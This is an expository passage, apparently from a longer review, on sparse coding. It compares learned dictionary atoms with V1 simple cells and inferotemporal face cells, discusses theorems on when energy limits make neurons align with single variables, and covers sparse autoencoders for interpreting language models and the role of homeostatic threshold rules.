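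Researchers checked the atoms learned from photographs against simple cells, the edge-selective neurons in V1. Both are selective for position, orientation and width, and their measurements are fairly close. A simple cell typically responds to stripe widths over a range of about 1.5 octaves, where an octave is a factor of two, and its receptive field is about twice as long as it is wide. The atoms averaged 1.1 octaves and a length-to-width ratio of 1.3, so they were somewhat more selective for width and noticeably less elongated.

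Principal component analysis, an older method, finds the patterns that account for the most variation in brightness. These patterns spread across the whole patch and mostly look nothing like receptive fields. They look the same even when the images' edges have been removed by scrambling, as long as the pairwise correlations between pixels remain, whereas sparse coding is sensitive to structure that those correlations miss.

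The receptive fields of simple cells include small, unoriented ones and very elongated ones. In *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, Rehn and Sommer (2007) showed that earlier models failed to predict this range of shapes. They blamed the models' "soft" sparseness, which limits average activity. Their own network limits the number of active neurons, and it reproduced the shapes much better.

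In the worked example, the soft penalty removed the horizontal atom but also shrank the vertical coefficient from 1.5 to 1.3. Matching pursuit instead limits the number of atoms used. It picks the atom that overlaps most with the patch, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on what remains until it reaches the limit. With a limit of one, it would choose the vertical atom and keep the full coefficient of 1.5. Perrinet found that learning with matching pursuit also produces edge-like atoms.

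Even if the learned features matched the shapes of simple cells' receptive fields perfectly, the model would leave much of visual cortex unexplained. Olshausen and Field acknowledged that it did not explain simple cells that prefer one direction of motion, or the strongly nonlinear responses of neurons at later stages.

### Other objectives that yield edges

Several other learning methods, including independent component analysis (ICA), produce similar filters. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that ICA searches for components that are statistically independent, whereas sparse coding searches for a description with few active components. In practice the two aims overlap. Olshausen and Field wanted independent coefficients and used sparseness to get them. Their penalty is equivalent to assuming that the coefficients are independent and usually close to zero.

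*Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) shows that sparse coding, ICA and models of plastic neural networks can all take the same mathematical form. A broad class of learning rules of this form produces orientation-selective receptive fields from natural images. The networks that Bricken and colleagues trained to remove noise developed similar receptive fields without a penalty on activity.

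So the resemblance to V1 is weak evidence that V1 maximises sparseness. If many objectives lead to oriented filters, finding such filters in the cortex is little help in working out which objective it follows, if any.

The same fact is encouraging for the recovery test, because quite different learning methods find the same kind of unit. The edges evidently come from the photographs rather than from one particular penalty. But two methods can both learn edges without learning the same set of edges, and Rehn and Sommer's comparison shows that the filters' shapes depend on the type of sparseness.

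### Is an edge a concept?

By the response test, one of Olshausen and Field's units might detect roughly "a vertical edge of this width, here", but none stands for even "vertical edge" in general. If the edge moves by several pixels, a different unit responds. Each unit responds the same way whether the edge belongs to a tree trunk, a shadow or a stripe on a shirt. The unit detects a real property of the image, but that property is closer to a reusable part than to a concept.

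Orientation is a better candidate for a real variable, but no single unit represents it, because it varies continuously and each unit covers only a small range. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found a similar arrangement in InceptionV1, an artificial vision network. Researchers had known for years that some of its neurons detect curves. Fel and colleagues showed that each of these neurons responds to part of the same continuous structure.

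A standard sparse autoencoder handles such structures badly because each latent has only one direction. Fel and colleagues tested this on artificial data made from known factors, some of which were curved, such as circles and spheres. The standard autoencoder's best-matching latent accounted for about 53% of the variation in a factor. When they grouped directions into blocks and applied sparsity to whole blocks, the best block accounted for 93% to 97%.

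Sparse coding can also learn features for parts of an object where a person would name the whole. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) describe sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for vision models that split one object among several latents. The latent that supposedly detects the object then fails to fire on parts of it. They trace this partly to the loss, which treats every image patch separately. Shuffling the patches leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not favour a latent that covers a connected region. When they added terms that link neighbouring patches, the SAE recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 artificial settings.

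Olshausen and Field's objective function also treats each patch separately. Their patches were 16 pixels wide, so the algorithm could not learn about anything larger. The fact that it learned units for edges but none for trees is therefore not evidence for or against sparse coding's ability to find concepts.

### The shortcut in a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders apply the same equation to a network's activations, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. They again minimized squared error plus a penalty on total activity. They multiplied each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom, so that training could not lower the penalty just by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening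 the atoms.

Olshausen and Field's method differs from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) mainly in inference. Its units inhibit one another until their activities settle, and this process starts over for every image patch. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), solving for each input separately does not scale to modern language models. An SAE's encoder instead estimates all the coefficients in one pass, as weighted sums plus constants, and the simplest version sets negative results to zero.

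With the two line atoms above, a well-trained encoder would not need inhibition, because its weights could subtract the overlap in advance. This stops working when there are more atoms than input dimensions. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that such an encoder cannot recover all sparse codes exactly, even when full inference could. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap.

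For example, suppose each input has two numbers and the dictionary has three atoms that point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. The three atoms add up to zero. If coefficients can't be negative and at most two are active, every input has exactly one code.

For simplicity, suppose an encoder has no added constants and recovers all these codes. Atom 1 alone must give latent 1 a value of 1. Atom 2 alone must give latent 1 a value of zero or less, so that latent 1 stays off. When both atoms are present, the encoder adds the two values, and the total must again be 1, so atom 2 must contribute exactly zero to latent 1. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so atoms 1 and 2 both contribute zero to latent 3. But atom 3 is minus the sum of atoms 1 and 2, so it must also contribute zero to latent 3. Recovering the code for atom 3 requires it to contribute 1, so no such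 encoder exists.

These errors can completely hide a weak feature when a strong one is present. Suppose the encoder's weights are the atoms, and the input contains atom 1 with weight 1 and atom 2 with weight 0.3. The two atoms overlap by −0.5, so latent 2 receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and stays off.

O'Neill and colleagues compared full sparse coding with an SAE on artificial data with 16 true features, 8 input dimensions and 3 features active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, the average correlation between recovered and true coefficients was more than 10% higher for sparse coding than for the SAE. Klindt and colleagues suggest that imperfect inference may help explain why different SAEs do not always find the same features.

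The results on a real language model were less clear-cut. O'Neill and colleagues trained an SAE, full sparse coding, and an SAE with an extra encoder layer on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,896 latents for 768 dimensions. GPT-4o wrote a description of each of 500 latents per method, and another copy of GPT-4o used the description to predict which texts would activate the latent. The median score, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.6 for both the standard SAE and full sparse coding, and 0.83 for the SAE with the extra layer.

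A better encoder therefore seems to help, but the experiment doesn't show that full inference helps. O'Neill and colleagues attribute full inference's low score to poor tuning, and its reconstructions were indeed worse than the SAE's. A high score means only that a description predicts when a latent fires, which is part of the response test. It cannot show that the latent is one of the network's true features.

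### Neurons as factors and neurons as data

Olshausen and Field's model and a sparse autoencoder use the same equation, but neurons have different roles in it. In the former, the data is an image and the neurons are the coefficients, whereas a sparse autoencoder takes the activities of neurons as data and its latents are the coefficients. Sparsity alone therefore does not make a latent the counterpart of a simple cell.

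Olshausen and Field could check their atoms against simple cells, which exist independently of any model. The atoms could have failed this check, as those of principal component analysis did. Nobody can record from the latents of a language model to see whether an SAE has found the right ones. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge having no gold standard for judging a dictionary. They used the training loss as a stand-in and said that a different sparsity weight or a different objective might have been a better guide.

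The energy argument does not apply to latents either, because they are part of a separate tool and Claude saves no energy when one stays off. Templeton and colleagues chose the weight of the sparsity penalty and trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 2% in the smallest. These dead latents wasted some of the analysts' computing time but had no effect on the language model.

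The sparse model assumes that its data are sums of parts, which is doubtful for photographs but may suit a network's activations better. Klindt and colleagues compared a picture containing both an elephant and a pink ball with separate pictures of each. Adding the separate pictures gives a blurry mixture, but adding a vision network's responses to them gives a good approximation of its response to the combined picture. Across ten such examples, the effect was clear in the network's activations and absent in the pixels. This is a small sample, but it supports the assumption for activations.

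The closest biological counterpart to a latent is a quantity researchers compute from recorded neurons. Klindt and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers formed "virtual neurons" from weighted combinations of real or artificial ones. On average, these were easier to interpret than individual units, both in artificial vision networks and in recordings of neural responses to images.

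Real neurons can in principle play either role, and Zhou and Klindt analyse the two cases separately. In the first, a network has exactly as many neurons as there are variables, and each neuron follows one variable if further conditions hold. In the second, the network keeps only a compressed mixture of the variables, and recovering them requires an additional step of applying sparse coding to the neurons' activity.

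## When limits on energy make one neuron follow one variable

The fruit fly's Kenyon cells show that a code can save energy with units that have no obvious meaning. But Levy and Baxter's calculation left out the fact that a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero. Theorists who added this limit have proved that, under certain conditions, each neuron in the code that uses the least energy follows a single variable. They call such a code axis-aligned because, if the variables are the axes of a graph, each neuron's weights point along one axis.

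### Why mixing variables costs more

The simplest proof is Theorem 1 of Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. It has five assumptions:

- The variables e₁, e₂ and so on are statistically independent. Each has a mean of zero, the same variance, and a range from −a to a.
- The code is linear, so each neuron's rate is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant baseline.
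- No rate is ever negative.
- The variances of the neurons' rates add up to a fixed total. Without this, the cheapest code would be silence.
- Energy is the average squared rate, summed over neurons, and the code uses as little of it as the other conditions allow.

It follows that every neuron depends on at most one variable.

Two neurons and two variables are enough to see why. Suppose both variables are uniform, with all values between −a and a equally likely. A neuron that follows e₁ needs a baseline of a to keep its rate from going negative, because e₁ can be as low as −a. Its rate is then e₁ + a. Its average squared rate is the variance plus the square of the mean, which is a²/3 + a², or about 1.33a².

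A neuron with the rate 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ plus a baseline also has a variance of a²/3, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. But the weighted sum falls to −1.4a when e₁ is at its lowest and e₂ at its highest, so the baseline has to be 1.4a. The average squared rate is a²/3 + 1.96a², or about 2.29a². A partner with the rate 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ + 1.4a uses the same energy. The mixed pair carries the same information as an aligned pair but uses about 70% more energy.

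If rates could be negative, none of these neurons would need a baseline and each would use a²/3 in energy. Limiting energy therefore favours aligned neurons only when rates have a lower limit.

Theorem 1 doesn't limit how many neurons follow the same variable, since four copies of a neuron, each at half the rate, use the same energy as the original. It also allows a code in which one neuron follows e₁, the rest are silent, and nothing represents e₂.

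Johnston and colleagues found that mixed codes resist noise better for the same energy. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which doesn't cover their mixed units because those respond to combinations such as "red square", and no weighted sum of colour and shape does that. Whittington and colleagues have a separate proof for categories, of which exactly one is present at a time. It shows that in the code that uses the least energy, each neuron responds to at most one category. Which units save energy therefore depends on what later neurons need to read out. The result is a unit for "red square" if they need each combination of colour and shape as its own category, and separate units for colour and shape if they need those as separate quantities.

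### The correction to Theorem 2

In Theorem 1 the neurons have direct access to the variables, which is unrealistic. In Theorem 2 they receive only a mixture, x = De, and weighted sums of their rates must rebuild x exactly. The theorem assumes that all variables affect x equally strongly and in directions at right angles to one another, and that the total size of the read-out weights is fixed. In the linear, non-negative codes that use the least energy, each neuron again follows at most one variable, and every variable now has at least one neuron that follows it.

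The theorem as published in 2023 is false because it didn't require the code to be linear. Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error, and Whittington and colleagues have since added the condition and a counterexample. Suppose two variables, e₁ and e₂, are each uniform between −1 and 1, and let u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. One neuron fires at rate u when u is positive, a second fires at rate −u when u is negative, and each is otherwise silent. Another pair does the same for v. Subtracting the rates within each pair gives u and v, from which e₁ and e₂ can be recovered. Every neuron mixes the two variables, yet none needs a baseline, and the average energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with read-out weights of the same size.

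Similar pairs for e₁ and e₂ would also use 2/3. So once neurons can split a variable's positive and negative values between them, saving energy no longer favours the aligned code in this example. Two real neurons could easily form such a pair, because a neuron with a threshold is silent over part of its input's range.

### What the simulations add

The corrected theorems cover only linear codes, so the evidence for nonlinear ones comes from simulations. Whittington and colleagues scrambled six independent variables with a random rotation and trained small networks to compute weighted sums of the variables. The training penalised negative firing rates, high activity and large weights. With all three penalties, each hidden unit came to follow one variable, but when the experimenters removed any one penalty, the units still responded to mixtures of variables.

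Networks with five hidden layers also separated the variables, in every layer. When the experimenters cubed the inputs first, the early layers, which had to undo the distortion, still mixed the variables, and only the later layers separated them. The same constraints also worked in a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few noisy numbers and rebuilds the image from them. On computer-drawn scenes with six known variables, it separated the variables about as well as, and often better than, methods designed for the purpose.

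A sparsity penalty alone did not separate the variables at any strength tested. A simple example gives some intuition, with two variables that are uniform between −1 and 1 and two units that can be negative. If each unit equals one variable, their absolute activities add up to 1 on average. If the units are u and v from the counterexample, the average total is 0.94, so a penalty on total activity slightly favours the mixture.

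The sparsity penalty did separate six categories when only one was present at a time, because giving each category its own unit lowers total activity. For example, when one of two categories is present with strength 1, separate units have a total activity of 1, while u and v have a total of 1.41. A sparsity penalty can therefore isolate variables that are usually absent, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a variable that is always present and takes large values as often as small ones. The same should hold for the penalty in a sparse autoencoder.

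### Which combinations of values occur

Few real variables are independent. Tall people tend to be heavier, and rooms with ovens tend to have sinks. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed that a neuron can follow one variable even when the variables aren't independent. Whether it does depends mainly on the variables' joint range, the set of combinations that ever occur.

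They considered linear, non-negative codes that rebuild the variables exactly and minimise the energy of both activity and weights. Measure each variable sⱼ from its mean, and choose its sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. Every neuron in the cheapest code then follows at most one variable if and only if, for every way w of weighting the variables,

(min Σ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ min sⱼ)².

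The minima are taken over the data, and the angle brackets are averages. The first term is the squared baseline that a mixed neuron would need. The middle term, a sum over all pairs of different variables, corrects for correlations. The right-hand side is the sum of the squared baselines that separate neurons with the same weights would need.

Suppose two variables are each −1 or 1, equally often, and they agree 90% of the time. Their correlation is 0.8. For a neuron that adds them, the left side is 4 + 1.6 = 5.6 and the right side is 2. For a neuron that subtracts one from the other, the left side is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, which is still more than 2. Every other mixture also satisfies the inequality, so the code that uses the least energy represents the two variables with separate neurons, even though they disagree only 10% of the time.

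The opposite happens when the data fill a diamond evenly, so that |s₁| + |s₂| is never more than 1. The variables are uncorrelated and each still ranges from −1 to 1, but they are never extreme at the same time. A neuron that adds them needs a baseline of only 1, so the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. The code that uses the least energy now mixes the variables. The diamond is a square standing on one corner, so the sum s₁ + s₂ and the difference s₁ − s₂ vary independently, and the neurons follow these instead.

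Extreme cases matter so much that deleting a single point from a dataset Dorrell and colleagues built switched the best code from separate to mixed. They also trained a nonlinear network to report which of nine regions of an image contained a lit pixel and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. Removing combinations at the corners of the nine-by-nine grid of regions and positions made the hidden units mix the two variables, but removing combinations on the diagonal did not. Correlating region and position while keeping every combination caused less mixing than removing the corners did.

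In the earlier example, every ball lies on grass, so the photographs never show a ball on pavement. If they show bare pavement, bare grass and a ball on grass equally often, the inequality fails for a neuron that fires for grass without a ball. At least one neuron in the code that uses the least energy then combines "ball" with "grass". This happens because of the photographs, not because of how the network learned from them.

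This may also explain the results of two experiments on grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the cells' grid patterns, but the cells still encoded only space. Boccara and colleagues found that the patterns warped towards the rewards, so the cells encoded both space and reward. Space and reward were correlated in both experiments, although Whittington and colleagues had suggested that they were independent in Butler's. Butler's animals were much more likely to find rewards in some places than in others.

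According to Dorrell and colleagues, the results differed because Butler's animals also foraged for randomly placed rewards, so every combination of location and reward could occur, while Boccara's rewards stayed in a few fixed places all day. In simulations, networks that tracked both their own position and a reward kept the two in separate units unless every room had fixed rewards, in which case the units mixed them. The theory fits both experiments, but it came after the data, and nobody has yet tested it by changing the range of rewards in animals.

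One limit of the theory is that it requires perfect reconstruction, so a combination that occurs once in a million cases counts as much as a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed errors, their networks ignored very rare combinations. An experimenter can also mistake a pure neuron for a mixed one. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal keeping track of three objects with correlated positions, and each unit followed one object. If an experimenter knew of only two objects, the units for the third would appear to respond to a mixture of those two.

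### Exactly enough neurons

Theorems 1 and 2 assume that neurons respond linearly to the variables. Zhou and Klindt derive this linearity for networks that learn to classify. In their model, an unknown nonlinear function turns n variables into an input, such as an image. A network with m neurons uses weighted sums of the neurons' activity to assign probabilities to labels. They also assume that the true log-odds between any two labels are a weighted sum of the variables. Let n′ be the number of independent combinations of variables that the labels depend on. If m is at least n′, the neurons' activity in every network with the lowest possible error is linear in the variables, apart from activity that doesn't affect the probabilities.

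The assumption about the labels thus makes the network linear, but it still allows any linear mixture of the variables, so it gives only the weak form of identifiability. To reach the strong form, Zhou and Klindt add non-negative firing rates, a fixed amount of variance within each label, and minimal energy. The variables must also be non-negative, and for any given label each must follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. If there are also exactly as many neurons as variables, each neuron equals a different variable times a positive constant.

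Mixing again uses more energy, this time because it raises the mean rate, not because of a baseline. If two such variables each have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 for a given label, a neuron that follows one of them has an average squared rate of 1 + 1 = 2. A neuron that mixes them with weights 0.8 and 0.6 has the same variance but a mean of 1.4, so its average squared rate is 1 + 1.96 = 2.96. Weights of 0.8 and −0.6 are impossible because the rate would be negative whenever the second variable was large and the first was small.

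Having exactly as many neurons as variables also rules out the counterexample to Theorem 2 that used four neurons for two variables, because without spare neurons there is no activity the read-out can ignore.

Zhou and Klindt tested this with five variables and 100 labels. They scored alignment by pairing each neuron with one variable and averaging the correlations, so a score of 1 is perfect. All the networks recovered the variables up to a linear mixture, but aligning each neuron with one variable took much longer. Only 3 of 10 runs with non-negative units reached 0.90 within a million training steps. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, all 10 did.

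When the experimenters relaxed the assumptions one at a time, it mattered much more in these experiments that the variables were non-negative than that the neurons were. With weight decay, even units that could be negative scored 0.968. But the score fell to 0.77 when the experimenters flipped the signs of the variables 10% of the time, and to 0.05 when they flipped them half the time. This is a problem for the biological explanation, because many variables, such as an object's horizontal position or the change in its speed, have no natural minimum at zero.

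### More variables than neurons

If variables outnumber neurons, each variable can't have its own neuron, but sparse coding may still recover the variables from the neurons' joint activity. This depends on the spark of the matrix in which each column holds one variable's effect on all the neurons. The spark is the smallest number of columns that add up to zero when each is multiplied by some nonzero weight. The spark condition requires this number to be greater than 2k when at most k variables are active at a time. Two different patterns of at most k active variables differ in at most 2k variables, so the condition guarantees that they produce different activity.

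For example, suppose variable X activates only neuron 1, Y activates only neuron 2, and Z activates both equally. No column is a multiple of another, but X's and Y's columns add up to Z's, so the spark is 3. That is enough to identify the variable if only one is active at a time. But if two can be active at once, X and Y together produce the same activity as Z alone, so no method can distinguish them.

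Zhou and Klindt consider labels that depend on the variables only through a smaller set of n′ combinations, for which the spark condition holds. They prove that the condition still holds in the trained network if it has at least n′ neurons. Anyone who knows how the variables affect the neurons can then work out which variables are active. But an analyst using a sparse autoencoder has to learn those effects from the neurons' activity alone.

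*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves that sparse samples can, in principle, determine the dictionary that generated them. With enough suitably varied samples and a dictionary that meets the spark condition, any other dictionary of the same size that rebuilds all the samples exactly, using at most k atoms for each, must contain the same atoms up to order and scale.

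The proof is short when k is 1. Every sample is a multiple of one true atom and also of one atom in the rival dictionary, so each true atom is a multiple of some rival atom. Two true atoms can't be multiples of the same rival atom, because they would then be multiples of each other and break the spark condition. The atoms of the two dictionaries therefore match one to one.

For larger k, the guarantee requires a lot of data. If the active variables take random values, k + 1 samples of every possible set of k active variables are enough. With a thousand variables and ten active, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ samples. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but Hillar and Sommer don't prove this.

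Researchers wanted to explain how one brain region could recover a large sparse code sent through a narrow bundle of fibres. As an illustration, they describe an experiment in which image patches were compressed by half with random weights before sparse coding was applied. The learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating each coefficient with the original patches revealed the familiar edges. The appearance of a dictionary's atoms is therefore a poor guide to what its units represent.

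Zhou and Klindt also measured how well recovery works in practice, using 16 variables and 8 neurons. When the method was given the dictionary, which describes how each variable affects the neurons, it recovered the variables almost perfectly with one, two or three active at a time. When it also had to learn the dictionary, the average correlation with the true variables was about 0.86 with one active variable and markedly lower with two or three.

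The 0.86 is lower than it should be. With one active variable, every sample lies on one of 16 lines, so the samples contain enough information to identify the variables, and the shortfall must come from the learning procedure. Real activity is noisier and surely has more than three active variables at a time, so the decline is a bad sign for sparse autoencoders, though larger networks may have more room to keep variables separate.

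None of the guarantees hold if the network has fewer than n′ neurons. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best network is then generically nonlinear in the variables. They ran a test with n′ = 8. With 2, 4 or 6 neurons, nonlinear networks made smaller errors than linear ones, and with 8 or 10, both types made almost none. A dictionary represents activity as a sum of fixed patterns, but the variables do not combine this way in a network that is too small.

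Klindt and colleagues expect the variables in the world to far outnumber the units of any network. This is compatible with the theory only if the task's labels depend on no more independent combinations of those variables than there are neurons, though every variable can contribute to those combinations.

### Neurons for faces

The best-known evidence for aligned neurons comes from inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao described a simple rule for neurons there that respond to faces. As *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* states it, a cell's response is

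r = c·f + c₀.

The list f describes a face's shape, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth, and its appearance, which is the texture left after shape is removed. The list c holds the cell's weights, called its preferred axis, and c₀ is a constant.

Whittington and colleagues count this as evidence that neurons align with the variables behind the data. It supports their assumption of linearity, since the equation has the same form as theirs. But any linear neuron has a preferred axis, including one that computes 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ + 1.4a. Their theorem makes the stronger prediction that c should have only one non-zero entry if f lists the right variables. Chang and Tsao's rule doesn't require that. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, also rejected the claim that the finding had "cracked the code" for recognising faces, pointing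 out that researchers had proposed population codes for faces long before.

A better test has to show whether the neurons' own axes are special. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) used earlier recordings of 159 neurons in macaques that viewed 2,100 faces. They used the same faces to train a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with extra pressure to keep its units independent. They then measured how well a single unit of the network, rather than a blend of several, could explain each neuron's responses.

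The β-VAE scored higher on this measure than every other model Higgins and colleagues tried, including a handcrafted model of faces. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from the score that small groups of real neurons got when compared with the whole population. When the researchers replaced the neurons with random linear mixtures of them, which contain much the same information, the β-VAE's score dropped sharply. Across 400 networks, those that separated the variables better also matched the neurons better, with a correlation of 0.96. A random code as sparse as the β-VAE's did much worse, so sparseness doesn't explain the match.

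This is fairly strong evidence that the neurons' axes aren't arbitrary. The evidence that they correspond to nameable variables is weaker. Some β-VAE units seemed to follow gender or a smile, and some neurons matched those units. But when 300 people chose labels for the 11 units from a list of 17 options, average agreement on a unit's most popular label was 32%, compared with 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% to 71% across units.

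*Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* describes an earlier study that used simpler stimuli, shapes that varied in curvature, tapering and aspect ratio. Each inferotemporal neuron responded strongly to changes in one of these properties and significantly less to changes in the others. So these neurons favour a single variable but don't respond to it exclusively.

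Many comparisons of brains and networks couldn't have detected any of this. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, note that the usual methods analyse the geometry of a whole population and ignore how individual neurons are tuned. These methods therefore give much the same result for an aligned code and a rotated one. Axes are "privileged" if units align with them more than with other rotations that carry the same information. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that units selective for particular classes also arise in networks that have no information about the biological importance of faces or food. It proposes that nonlinear activation functions are responsible, because they make some rotations of a code easier to compute with than others. Keeping firing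 rates non-negative is one such nonlinearity, so this explanation is close to Whittington's, but it doesn't involve energy.

More recent recordings show that a neuron's axis can change within a fraction of a second. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that face cells' axes for faces and for other objects are uncorrelated. Just after a face appeared, the cells used their object axis, then switched to their face axis at about 100 milliseconds. None of the theorems allows for this, since they give each neuron one fixed set of weights. Studies that average a neuron's spikes over the whole response, as Higgins and colleagues did, may blend two codes.

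### Which assumptions brains and language models break

Some violations of the theorems' assumptions seem harmless. In the theorems, energy use is proportional to the square of the firing rate, but each spike uses roughly the same energy, so real energy use is closer to proportional to the rate itself. Measured that way, the aligned neuron in the first example uses a and the mixed one uses 1.4a, so the conclusion still holds. Dorrell and colleagues also show that their main result holds for other measures of activity.

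Spare neurons are a bigger problem, because brains have many neurons with similar tuning. Higgins and colleagues found that small groups of recorded neurons didn't score perfectly against the full population, because other neurons responded in similar ways. With spare neurons and thresholds, pairs of neurons that mix variables can use as little energy as pairs aligned with single variables. Real variables also have some combinations of extreme values that never occur. Toddlers don't have beards, for example, so a brain that saves energy in the way Dorrell and colleagues describe might well mix age and facial hair in single neurons.

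Language models are even further from the conditions for aligned units. The activations that Templeton and colleagues decomposed can be negative, and high activity takes no extra energy. If superposition is common, there are also far more variables than dimensions. The remaining option is to recover the variables with a sparse dictionary. This requires that the variables are rarely active, that the spark condition holds, and that the task depends on no more combinations of variables than the model has dimensions. Nobody knows whether these requirements are met for language. Zhou and Klindt say the largest gap in their account is whether a true set of sparse variables exists, which they call "perhaps a philosophical question". Their linearity result also concerns the activity from which a network's answer is computed directly, while Templeton and colleagues used a layer in the middle of the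 model.

Finally, the uniqueness theorem holds only if reconstruction is exact and the dictionary is the right size. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct their inputs with some error, and their users choose the dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of three different sizes on the same model, so at most one of them can be the right size.

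## How firing-rate regulation shapes what each unit stands for

Most sparse coding networks also need a rule that keeps each unit's activity near a set level. Neurons regulate their own activity in a similar way, which biologists call homeostasis. This regulation keeps activity stable, but how often a unit can fire also affects which inputs it learns from, and therefore what it comes to represent.

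### Why some units never learn

In sparse coding, only active units learn. A unit that matches the images slightly better at the start is active more often, so it learns more and comes to match them even better. Perrinet points out that in the extreme case a single unit would do all the learning. It would respond to every image, so its activity would carry no information.

Suppose half the inputs are a vertical bar and half a horizontal bar, and only the better-matching of two units responds to each input. Unit A starts with an overlap of 0.5 with the vertical bar and 0.4 with the horizontal bar, and unit B starts with 0.3 and 0.2. Unit A responds to every input and becomes a blend of the two bars, with an overlap of about 0.7 with each, while unit B never changes.

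Now each unit subtracts a threshold from its overlap before the two are compared, and A's threshold rises for as long as A wins more than half the time. A leads by 0.4 on the vertical bar and 0.5 on the horizontal one. Once A's threshold exceeds B's by more than 0.4, B starts to win the vertical bar and learns it. A then learns only from horizontal bars, so it loses the vertical half of its pattern, and each unit ends up with one bar.

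In this case regulation produces meaningful units, but it helps that the two bars are equally common.

### Thresholds that follow a target rate

Földiák published a network with self-adjusting thresholds in 1990. Its units are either on or off, and after every input each unit's threshold changes by

γ(y − p),

where y is 1 if the unit was active and 0 if it was silent, p is the target share of inputs, and γ is a small step size. With a target of 5%, one response raises the threshold as much as 19 silences lower it. The threshold stops drifting only when the unit responds to one input in 20.

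The lecture notes *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* (伊達, 2005) give two further rules for the network. Inhibition between two units grows if they are active together for more than a fraction p² of inputs, the fraction expected if the units were independent. Whenever a unit is active, its connection from each pixel moves towards that pixel's current value, so the connection settles at the pixel's average value over the inputs that activate the unit.

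A threshold can affect what a unit stands for, even though it contains no pattern itself, because it determines which inputs go into the average that forms the unit's pattern. If the threshold falls, poorer matches also activate the unit, and its pattern drifts towards them.

Földiák first tried the network on 8-by-8-pixel images in which each of 16 lines appeared with probability 1/8. The network had 16 units, and each came to respond to one line. Each unit's target firing rate was also 1/8, so a unit met it by responding to exactly one line.

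SAILnet is one of seven later sparse coding networks that Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020) list as building on Földiák's approach. Its threshold rule is nearly the same as his but counts spikes. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, trained a 1,536-unit version on 256-pixel image patches. The whole network fired about 75 spikes per patch on average, or about one spike per unit for every 20 patches. A unit can reach that rate by firing once for 5% of patches or five times for 1% of them. The rule therefore fixes a unit's total activity but leaves some freedom in how many inputs it responds to.

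Engineers use similar rules. *Real-time execution of SNN models with synaptic plasticity for handwritten digit recognition* describes a network in which each spike raises a neuron's threshold and the increase then fades. This is meant to make all neurons fire at similar rates but respond to different shapes. Equal rates suit the task because collections of handwritten digits usually contain about as many threes as sevens.

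### One network, three dictionaries

Perrinet tested how regulation affects a dictionary by training the same network with different rules. The inputs were patches of outdoor photographs, 21 by 21 pixels with the corners masked. The dictionary had 676 atoms for 441 pixels, and matching pursuit chose 21 atoms for each patch. If all atoms were used equally, each would appear in 3.1% of the codes.

One version had no homeostasis beyond keeping all atoms the same length. Another used Olshausen and Field's rule of keeping all coefficients equally variable. The last used histogram equalisation, which compares each atom's overlap with that atom's own history. Suppose atom A's overlap with a patch is 8 and its usual overlap is about 10, while atom B's overlap is 4 and its usual overlap is about 2. Ordinary matching pursuit chooses A because 8 is more than 4, whereas histogram equalisation chooses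 B because 4 is unusually high for B.

Without homeostasis, some atoms learned early and matching pursuit kept selecting them, so the finished dictionary represented edges unevenly. Olshausen and Field's rule still left large differences in how the network used its atoms. With histogram equalisation, matching pursuit selected all atoms equally often, and they formed a more even set of oriented edges, which Perrinet considers closer to what physiologists find in visual cortex.

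Perrinet also compared a cost function, measured in bits, over ten runs. Olshausen and Field's rule ended at about the same value as no homeostasis, and histogram equalisation ended lower. The lower value is limited evidence for histogram equalisation, because the function penalises differences between the atoms' distributions of coefficients, which histogram equalisation is designed to remove. Perrinet reports that the code's accuracy hardly varied.

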